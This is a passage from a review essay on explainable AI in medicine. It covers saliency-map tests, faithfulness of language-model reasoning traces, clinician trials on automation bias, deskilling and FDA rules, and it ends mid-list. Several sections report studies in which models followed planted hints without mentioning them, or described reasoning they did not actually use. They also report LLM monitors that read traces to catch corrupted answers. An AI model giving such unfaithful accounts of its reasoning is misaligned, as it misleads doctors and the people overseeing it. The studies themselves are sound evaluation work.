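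Values such as "lactate 19, age 11" also don't show the steps the model took, such as whether it used a cut-off, or what the score would have been with a slightly lower lactate. "Not known" also needs a definition. The software commonly fills in a missing value with values from other patients and averages the results, which can create combinations that no real patient has. With 30 inputs, there are over a billion groups of inputs to consider, so the software usually has to sample them or use a shortcut.

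Different methods can therefore give different results without any of them being wrong. In this example, lactate adds 10 points if it is included first, 28 if it is included after age, and 19 according to SHAP. An explanation screen should at least make clear which of these figures it shows.

### Testing heat maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the best-known test of heat maps, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a faithful heat map should change a great deal. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, however much of the network the researchers randomized. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained network.

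Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a network trained on random diagnoses whose heat maps still highlighted the lungs convincingly.

Some methods were harder to judge. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the new map no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. A person looking at the two maps could easily have missed the difference.

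Later work narrowed these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, do respond to scrambling. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports an objection by Yona and Greenfeld that the test's results depend on the data, so it should not be the only basis for comparing methods. Passing the test also doesn't show that a heat map is accurate, because the map can depend on the network's weights and still misrepresent what they do.

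Other researchers have compared heat maps with the areas that people mark on chest X-rays. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* describes two such studies, both also from before 2025. Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on collapsed lungs and pneumonia, and concluded that heat maps need more scrutiny before people use them in medical imaging. The other study tested seven methods and found that Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

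*MedicalPatchNet*, a more recent paper, explains why the heat maps could differ from radiologists' markings and still be faithful to the network. A radiologist asked to mark an enlarged heart often outlines the whole heart, while a heat map may mark only the edges that distinguish it from a normal one. Both are reasonable. A heat map can also match radiologists' markings without being faithful. If a network detects fractures from the letter that shows which side of the body is on the film, a faithful heat map would highlight the letter. A map that highlighted the bones would match the radiologist's markings better but would be wrong about what the network used.

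Another approach is to show the network only the regions that a heat map ranks highest and see how well its prediction recovers. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, a 2024 study, tested seven heat-map methods this way on chest X-rays. The best method scored 0.735, but five of the seven, including Grad-CAM at 0.594, scored below the 0.683 for randomly chosen regions. Yet several of the low-scoring methods had produced the maps that looked most focused to the researchers, who advised caution in using the measure. Either the maps or the measure could be at fault, and it is hard to tell which because there is no independent record of what the network relied on.

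*MedicalPatchNet* avoids part of this problem by building the explanation into the model, which classifies an X-ray patch by patch. This is close to Rudin's advice to build interpretable models, though how the model classifies each patch is still opaque.

### Justifying a single decision

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam published an influential critique of these methods, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026), the three argued that for individual decisions, common explanation methods may fail to provide transparency, support trust or identify bias, and that these methods should not replace rigorous validation.

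A heat map shows where in an image something influenced the network's output, but not what it was. If the map highlights the lower left lung, the network may have responded to a cloudy area that suggests pneumonia, to a tube, or to a texture produced by the scanner. A radiologist who sees the cloudy area will naturally assume that the network responded to it too, and so supplies the justification that the heat map was meant to provide.

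Some replies defend the aim of explanation more than its methods. According to Mattioli and Pelillo, Christian Herzog argues against London that trust requires justification and accountability as well as accuracy. That may be right, but it is not a reason to believe that a particular heat map is accurate.

A better reply is that a faithful explanation can leave a lot out. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw on the philosopher Fleisher, who argues that an idealised account of a model may be enough for meaningful understanding. They define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined. By that standard, "lactate 19, age 11" falls short because it omits the interaction, but adding a line about it would largely fix the explanation.

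Whether Ghassemi and colleagues are right about a given explanation also depends on whether anyone can check it. If the screen shows that the sepsis score would be 22% without the antibiotics, the software can check this by running the model again without that input. The doctor can then use the result to decide about this patient, although it doesn't show whether 22% is accurate. A heat map doesn't provide anything that precise to check. Ghassemi and colleagues' argument also allows for explanations that cover many patients at once. For example, Gigiu used SHAP to find that a simulated sepsis model relied too heavily on age.

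### Whether reasoning traces mention what mattered

Language models can write out reasons for their outputs in sentences, which seems better than a heat map. Many researchers treat these reasoning traces as explanations of what the model did. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved such traces, and 14 of the 35 papers on medicine relied on them in this way.

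Researchers can test whether a trace is complete by adding something to the input that is meant to influence the answer, then checking whether the model's output mentions it. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. The sentence either gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong answer or asserted without evidence that the wrong answer was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they checked whether the response a user would read mentioned the added sentence.

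| Model | Chose the wrong answer after fabricated evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Responses mentioning the evidence | Responses mentioning the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion misled the models more often, and their responses mentioned it less. Something similar could happen when staff copy a wrong diagnosis from one progress note to the next until it looks like established history. A doctor reading the model's answer might see a good argument for the diagnosis and no sign that the model took the diagnosis from the old note.

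The traces revealed much more than the responses. Linzmayer and Elhadad could read the traces of two models, and 81% to 98% of those traces mentioned the planted sentence. When another language model looked for corrupted decisions, it caught up to 78% from a trace but at most 32% from a response, with false alarms on 5% of clean cases. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers had written the monitor's instructions using the same data. Without those instructions, it caught 46%. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full traces of their leading models, so a hospital using one of these would have only the response to check.

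In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions with a hint that named a wrong option. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. In these cases, Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Barez and colleagues cite earlier results on general questions, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

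These figures are hard to compare because the models, hints and rules for counting a mention all differed. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The tests also use exam questions with artificial hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful traces on ordinary, non-medical questions too. Models that write long traces before answering did better but were not entirely faithful.

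### Whether the stated reasons matter

A trace can also include facts or steps that made no difference to the answer. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 exam questions and name the clinical facts behind each answer. They then deleted those facts from the question one at a time, and only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. When Afolabi and colleagues blacked out the phrases that each reasoning step quoted from the question, the answer changed about 10% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing any single reasoning step changed the answer less than 2% of the time across 486 medical questions.

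The reasons may have been real despite these low figures. Crushing chest pain, a typical heart tracing and a raised troponin are each good reasons to diagnose a heart attack, but a doctor who ignored any one of them in a patient with all three would still make the diagnosis. Suppose an algorithm's predicted risk rises from 10% to 40% when either or both of two findings are present. If a patient has both, deleting one changes nothing, yet the Shapley formula gives each finding 15 percentage points.

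This could also explain what Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. Deleting a cited fact changed the answer less often when the model had been right (21%) than when it had been wrong (40%). They suspect that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards. But easy questions may contain more clues, and a model with low confidence in its answer may change it after almost any edit.

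They also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the facts they cited. However, a single model's lists shared only about 3% to 14% across repeated runs of the same question. Much of the mismatch may come from differences in wording.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, avoid some of these problems by editing the question and checking the reasoning trace as well as the answer. For example, when they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", one model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug. Across 11 models, 72.9% of such edits to severity, negation, age or sex left the answer unchanged and went unmentioned in the trace. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5%, so keeping it was usually not a mistake,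 but a trace that follows the evidence should still have mentioned the change.

Xu and colleagues also deleted steps from the traces or cut them short, then had the models continue from there, and accuracy barely changed. They call such traces "decorative", meaning that the text doesn't drive the answer. This is a weaker claim than calling the traces unfaithful, which would mean that they also misdescribe what does drive the answer. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and the researchers had no trace text from the three commercial models they tested.

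The best evidence that models do use their written reasoning comes from models that read scans. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) took the reasoning that two models had written about radiology images, changed one clinical detail that determined the answer, and had each model continue from the edited text. The answer changed to match the edit in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When the researchers presented the same text as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. These models therefore used what they had written, at least when it clearly pointed to a different answer. They followed changes between left and right least often, which is a concern for surgical planning.

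These findings are compatible because a trace can shape the answer and still omit the real reason. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces that had led to the planted answer without mentioning the planted sentence. They cut each trace short at various points and attached the opening part to the same question with the planted sentence removed. The more of the trace they kept, the more likely the model was to give the planted answer, which shows that the planted sentence had influenced the answer through the reasoning.

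A doctor can use a trace as an argument to check against the patient, so Lack and colleagues go too far when they conclude that people should stop asking models for reasons to show to users. If the trace cites a lactate of 4.1 and a new heart murmur, the doctor can look up the result, listen to the heart, and judge the argument by what they find. Faithfulness matters much more when the doctor needs to know what the model relied on, such as whether it had already taken the surgery into account or was repeating an old note.

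### Reading features inside a model

Researchers can also look inside the model. A network represents a scan as a long list of numbers, and any one number may respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the method for ordinary images. In simplified form, training minimises

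$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}(f(x))$$

Here $x$ is the original list, $f(x)$ is the set of features, and $\hat{x}$ is the list rebuilt from those features. The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then look at the images that activate a feature most strongly, give it a name such as "fluid around the lung", and test the name by altering the feature and checking how the model's output changes.

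Researchers have only recently applied the method to medical models. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) turned the features of a chest X-ray model into written reports, and one specialist radiologist assessed them. Other researchers applied the method to a pathology model that year, and *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) extended it to a language model for radiology.

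In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) report that such features reproduced up to 94.1% of the variation in the original lists of numbers. Ten features were enough to keep up to 87.8% of the performance on later tasks, and a radiologist could plausibly read through ten named features. But these are the best results, and what the features miss could include the rare finding that matters in a particular case. A language model supplied the names, which may be wrong or too broad. The features also describe how the network represents a scan, so someone would still have to trace how they lead to a diagnosis.

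Outside medicine, researchers have used evidence from inside models to show that the models' explanations of their own reasoning were false. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. In another case, a model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but the internal evidence showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

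*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate the clinical reasoning of language models. It describes the test in which Afolabi and colleagues blacked out parts of the question as the closest so far to a partial solution, but that test checked only whether the models' answers changed. Researchers could go further by planting a wrong diagnosis in a patient's notes and, when the written answer doesn't mention it, looking for its influence on the model's internal features.

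## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still not help a doctor tell when the model is wrong. A ward doctor who learns that antibiotics raised a patient's sepsis score might recognise a false alarm. But the doctor might also see a fast pulse and falling platelets in the same explanation, think they fit sepsis, and become more confident in an alert that deserved more doubt. Researchers can test which happens by giving clinicians correct and incorrect advice, with and without explanations, and comparing their decisions.

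### Two kinds of accuracy

Many researchers have measured trust instead. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four of them linked explanations to greater trust, but more trust is an improvement only when the algorithm is right.

Overall accuracy is a better measure, but it can hide the same problem. If the algorithm is right in a share $q$ of cases, then

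$$\text{clinicians' accuracy} = q \times a_{\text{right}} + (1-q) \times a_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $a_{\text{right}}$ is how often clinicians reach the correct answer when the algorithm is right, and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ is how often they do so when it is wrong.

Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time. Doctors who see only its output are right 90% of the time when the algorithm is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, so their overall accuracy is 80%. The hospital then adds an explanation that makes doctors more likely to agree with the algorithm. Now they are right 96% of the time when it is right and 25% of the time when it is wrong, and their overall accuracy rises to almost 82%. The hospital could truthfully report that explanations had improved diagnosis, although its doctors now catch fewer of the algorithm's mistakes.

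$a_{\text{wrong}}$ matters most for clinical authority, because the power to overrule advice is of little use to a doctor who can't tell when to use it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion too readily or to miss what the machine does not flag, lowers $a_{\text{wrong}}$. The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, lowers $a_{\text{right}}$.

### Heat maps and a biased model

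In the best-known experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They showed the clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

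Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations were heat maps laid over the X-ray, and one of the biased models rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

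| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with heat map | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding heat maps raised it by only about two. That increase was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points), so the heat maps may have had no effect or may have reversed more than half of the loss. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that hospitals can't rely on heat maps as a safeguard, but weaker evidence that heat maps are useless.

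The heat maps seem to have accurately shown what the model was using, including features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But clinicians had to infer a lot from them to benefit. They had to notice that the map marked the bones, realise that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, guess that the model was using them as a sign of age, and then discount the prediction. A written warning that the model flags everyone over 80 as likely to have pneumonia would have been much easier to use, but anyone who knew enough to write it should have fixed the model instead.

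### Explanations that make doctors readier to agree

Another experiment, in 2022, compared two kinds of explanation for advice on chest X-rays. The participants were 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI system. The advice was wrong for two of the eight. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas the diagnosis was based on, and the others saw the X-ray next to a typical example of the disease.

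| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped physicians when the advice was correct and made no clear difference when it was wrong, though the researchers warn that they had too few wrong cases to be sure. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether or not it was right. Because most of the advice was right, physicians with boxes were more accurate overall, at about 75% compared with about 70% for those without. This higher overall accuracy doesn't show that the boxes made physicians better at judging the advice.

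The drop in accuracy after wrong advice is more striking than the difference between the explanations. The researchers varied which X-rays came with wrong advice, so harder cases can't explain the drop. For one X-ray showing a collapsed lung, 97% of physicians who were advised of the correct diagnosis got it right, compared with 26% of those advised that it was pneumonia. No group read the X-rays without advice, so the experiment can't show how much of that gap came from correct advice helping and how much from wrong advice harming.

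Some experiments have found clearer benefits. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those using an AI with explanations reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those using a black-box AI. Balanced accuracy averages the share of diseased patients whom doctors catch and the share of healthy ones whom they clear. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the whole gain must have come from clearing more of the healthy X-rays, roughly 77% instead of 68%. That would spare many patients an unnecessary follow-up scan, but the explanations did not help radiologists find more lesions.

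The evidence on skin cancer is also positive but harder to interpret. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each. In the first round, the dermatologists saw the AI's diagnosis. In the second, they saw the same images with an explanation that named a feature dermatologists themselves look for and marked where it was. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

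With 8 melanomas and 8 moles, that is less than half an extra image classified correctly per dermatologist. This average covers 34 dermatologists who improved, 20 who got worse and 22 who stayed the same. Everyone saw the explanations second, so practice may have contributed to the gain, although Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before.

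The dermatologists may also have improved by agreeing with the AI more often. In Chanda and colleagues' eye-tracking data, dermatologists disagreed with the AI on 109 of 753 images in the first round and on 95 in the second. The AI had scored 86.5% on the image set these came from, higher than the dermatologists scored even with its help. Someone who follows a more accurate adviser slightly more often will usually become more accurate, even if they get no better at spotting the adviser's mistakes.

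In other experiments, nearly all the improvement came from the prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. The experiment was one of only eight studies, or 15.7% of those assessed, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

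### Reading a language model's reasoning

Language models produce explanations in sentences, which could help or hinder doctors in catching errors. Lack and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning looks like a person thinking, which makes it natural to treat the model as an expert and defer to it. They think deference also depends on whether readers believe the model knows more than they do. Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, but it cites earlier work in which an explanation raised people's trust even when its content was random.

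In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied 101 US radiologists to test whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no help. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

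The radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The detailed results don't fully support this. How often the radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis depended on the format, and in two of the formats also on whether the explanation contained errors:

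| Format | How often GPT-4 was right | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

Showing GPT-4's reasoning was much safer than showing a list of five possible diagnoses. A list may make doctors feel that they have considered everything, even when the right diagnosis is missing. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. They did better partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps.

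Spitzer and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4's answers and explanations were equally good or bad in all three formats. In those cases, accuracy was 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with the bare diagnosis and 78% without help, and the reasoning had no significant effect. A separate analysis, which used all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured the reasoning. Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, too few for a conclusive result. The experiment provides little evidence that seeing the reasoning makes doctors more likely to accept wrong answers than seeing a bare diagnosis does, and not much more evidence that it helps them catch errors.

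Mistakes in fluent medical text are hard to find. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians read medical information written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of the statements the model had made up, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. The clinicians did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher.

Ashoo also describes a randomised trial of physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received error-prone advice from a language model scored 76%, while a comparison group scored 90%. Ashoo writes that the training made no difference to automation bias. But if all the physicians had taken the training, the trial shows only that it didn't prevent the bias, which might have been worse without it.

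Part of the difficulty is that checking an answer properly takes time. Ashoo points out that it means making sure that the sources exist, that the model's account of them is accurate, and that its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. Confirming that the sources exist takes a minute, but checking the conclusion can take as long as working out the answer without AI, and a doctor with a full ward will probably skip that step.

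### Rejecting advice that was right

Doctors who overrule software too often can also harm patients. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on 50 head scans. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction alone, and with a prediction plus markings on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Rejecting its correct advice lowered performance more than following its wrong advice did. The participants came from 10 countries, according to *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, which appears to be an earlier report of the same experiment.

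Arithmetic may explain part of this result. If the AI is right on 40 of 50 scans, a clinician who rejects a tenth of its correct advice makes four mistakes. The clinician would have to follow the AI on four of the ten scans it got wrong to make as many mistakes by trusting it too much. The more accurate the AI is, the more mistakes a clinician makes by rejecting the same share of its correct advice.

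Correct advice with markings multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84 compared with no advice, so a clinician who was right on 80% of scans alone would be right on about 88%. This comparison doesn't show how much the markings added to a bare prediction. Participants rated marked predictions as slightly more useful than bare ones, but the marked predictions did not save a significant amount of time.

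Clinicians may also start to doubt software after seeing it fail. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites research showing that trust in an automated system drops quickly after an error and is hard to rebuild, and that physicians and patients forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a doctor's.

Most patients flagged by the sepsis alert don't have sepsis, so a doctor who dismissed every alert would usually be right, but would miss every sepsis case that only the software had caught. A useful explanation therefore has to help doctors recognize the occasional alert that needs action, whereas in the imaging experiments the advice was usually right and the explanation had to help them spot the occasional mistake. Good results in one setting may not carry over to the other.

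### Why the results differ

The evidence is mixed on whether experience changes how clinicians use explanations. In the X-ray experiment with boxes and examples, radiologists did better with boxes only when the software reported low confidence, while other physicians did better with them only when it reported high confidence. Chanda and colleagues found no link between years in dermatology and benefit from explanations.

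In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) watched 16 kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians use a system called AICare. It charts a patient's risk over time, lists the facts that most influenced the risk estimate, and adds a recommendation written by a language model. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively, tried to find fault with the AI's logic, and tended to take slightly longer. Junior clinicians, who were probably less able to spot a mistake, interacted with AICare less, did less checking, and used it mainly to organise their own analysis.

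AICare reduced the clinicians' mental workload and made them more confident, while their diagnostic accuracy stayed about the same. The lower workload is a benefit, but a doctor who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate has less reason to keep looking when a diagnosis is wrong. With only 16 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest change in accuracy.

When doctors see an AI's explanation also seems to matter. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports on research published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians performed best when they saw the model's prediction without any explanation. People relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. The findings suggest software should make users commit to a first impression before showing its output.

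A hospital can't fully do this with sepsis alerts, because an alert is meant to make the doctor look at a patient they weren't worried about. But the screen could at first show only that the patient needs a review, let the doctor record an estimate after examining her, and then show the 30% and the reasons for it. This would add perhaps half a minute to each alert. It would also leave a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the score, which the hospital would need in order to find out whether its doctors or its software had been right when they disagreed.

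Different types of explanation help clinicians catch different errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* looked at software that works out how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let users check whether the software had misread individual tumours, but not how it had combined them into an overall stage. Similarly, a list of the facts that raised a patient's sepsis score might help a doctor notice a mistyped pulse, but would not reveal that the model lowers the score when there are no recent blood tests.

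How software presents an explanation may matter less than what the explanation contains. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, gave five people with healthcare backgrounds the same explanations of a heart disease model through a dashboard and a chat assistant. Neither was clearly better. The assistant was easier to start using, while the dashboard showed information about the patient and the whole model side by side. All three interviewed participants wanted a combination.

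Five people are too few to show whether either form helps clinicians catch errors. However, one feature of the assistant is worth copying. Its language model selects which calculation to run, but the software sends the result straight to the screen without passing it through the model. The model therefore can't misreport the explanation, as a chatbot that summarised the result in its own words might.

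### The model's record on similar patients

A doctor can judge advice without knowing what produced it if they know how often such advice has been right before. Whether this works depends on which past cases the track record covers. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, which the paper calls the most common approach, did not improve decisions. Showing people how the AI had done on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong.

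The participants made better decisions with the system, though they did not report understanding it any better. This fits the reliabilist view that people can know when to rely on a method without knowing how it works. It also counts against the usual way of presenting a model's record as an overall accuracy figure, since a doctor who reads that a model is 85% accurate learns nothing about whether its output for a particular patient is wrong.

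For the ward patient, the screen might show that of the hospital's 40 past alerts for people who looked well in the first week after bowel surgery, 6 were for patients who had sepsis. That rate, 15%, is half the figure in the current alert and would give the doctor a specific reason to lower the estimate, which neither a heat map nor a list of influential facts can do.

Somebody would have to decide how widely to draw the group, since including more patients makes the record more precise but less relevant to the individual patient. Doctors on a busy ward also might not respond to such a figure the way participants in an experiment did.

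### What vignettes leave out

In nearly all these experiments, clinicians made the final decision and could reject the algorithm's advice without filling in a form or explaining why. Many still followed the advice when it was wrong. This is good evidence that the right to overrule an algorithm does not by itself enable clinicians to overrule it well, and that most of the explanations tested did little to help.

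Vignette studies are weaker evidence about what happens to patients. A clinician reading a vignette has to answer from what is on the page, while a doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, take blood cultures, ask the surgeon or come back in an hour. Any of these could correct a mistake that an experiment would count as final, so vignettes may exaggerate the harm from bad advice when doctors can check or revisit their decisions.

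Other differences point the opposite way. A volunteer looking at eight X-rays has no queue of patients and hasn't already dismissed 20 alerts that night. Yesil notes that interruptions, fatigue and worries about liability could make both kinds of error more common in practice. A clinician who is accountable for the result might check more carefully, or might follow the software because doing so is easier to defend.

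Researchers also choose how often the advice is wrong and in what way. Jabbour and colleagues biased half of the models' predictions, and no hospital would knowingly use software that was biased so often. Half of the lesions Chanda and colleagues showed dermatologists were melanomas, whereas most moles a dermatologist sees are harmless. A short experiment also gives clinicians little chance to learn when a model tends to be wrong. After six months, a ward doctor might know from experience that an alert goes off too easily after surgery, without ever seeing an explanation.

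A hospital that already tracks how often its doctors act on true and false sepsis alerts could test whether explanations help by showing them for a randomly chosen half of the alerts. The AI would be the same in both halves, so any difference in the doctors' responses beyond chance would come from the explanations.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Months of use could also make clinicians worse at judging advice. A doctor can correct an algorithm only by adding something it lacks, such as a careful examination or an independent reading of the scan. Doctors who do this less often because the software usually does it may gradually lose the ability. Zhu and colleagues cite warnings that automation can erode clinicians' implicit knowledge, and that novices are especially likely to follow incorrect advice because they lack confidence in their own judgement.

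The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to point out possible growths. The study compared procedures that doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

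That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work alone.

The study was observational, so the software may not have been the cause. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first, for instance if doctors tended to use the software on patients they thought more likely to have growths. The doctors may also have been busier. If the software was responsible, the doctors may have lost a habit of attention rather than a skill. Someone used to seeing a box appear around each growth might search less actively when no box is coming. That would probably be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a missed adenoma poses the same risk to the patient in either case.

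The result is also a reason not to expect explanations to solve this problem. Few explanations are clearer than a box drawn around a growth, which shows the doctor exactly what the software has found and lets the doctor check it at once. If detection fell anyway, it was not because the doctors were following output they couldn't understand.

Lim and colleagues hope that doctors will learn from transparent models. A sepsis screen that showed the reasons for its scores might teach a junior doctor to notice falling platelets, but it might equally teach them to rely on the screen to flag them. A hospital could find out by having doctors assess some patients before seeing any score and tracking the accuracy of those assessments from year to year. This would also keep doctors in practice. If their accuracy fell, the hospital would know that their agreement with the software had become a less useful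 check on it.

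## What law and professional rules require

None of the main American or European rules on clinical algorithms requires doctors to trace a model's whole calculation. Most require or recommend information about the model's provenance, and some also call for reasons for the output in a particular case. The European Union's AI Act also requires logs, which would help in replaying a calculation. The rules differ most in who has to supply the information and what happens if nobody does.

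### The American test for exempt software

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempted some clinical decision support software from US medical device law. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. Under the fourth, the developer must intend the software to let a health care professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets each criterion. This guidance isn't binding, and a developer may use another approach if it enables the same review.

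The first criterion excludes any software that analyses a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern such as a heart tracing. A program that reads X-rays is therefore a device no matter how well it explains its results. The second limits exempt software to medical information that clinicians can understand in context, such as laboratory results and guidelines. The third allows the software to make recommendations but not to replace or direct the professional's judgement.

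For the fourth criterion, the FDA makes recommendations under four headings:

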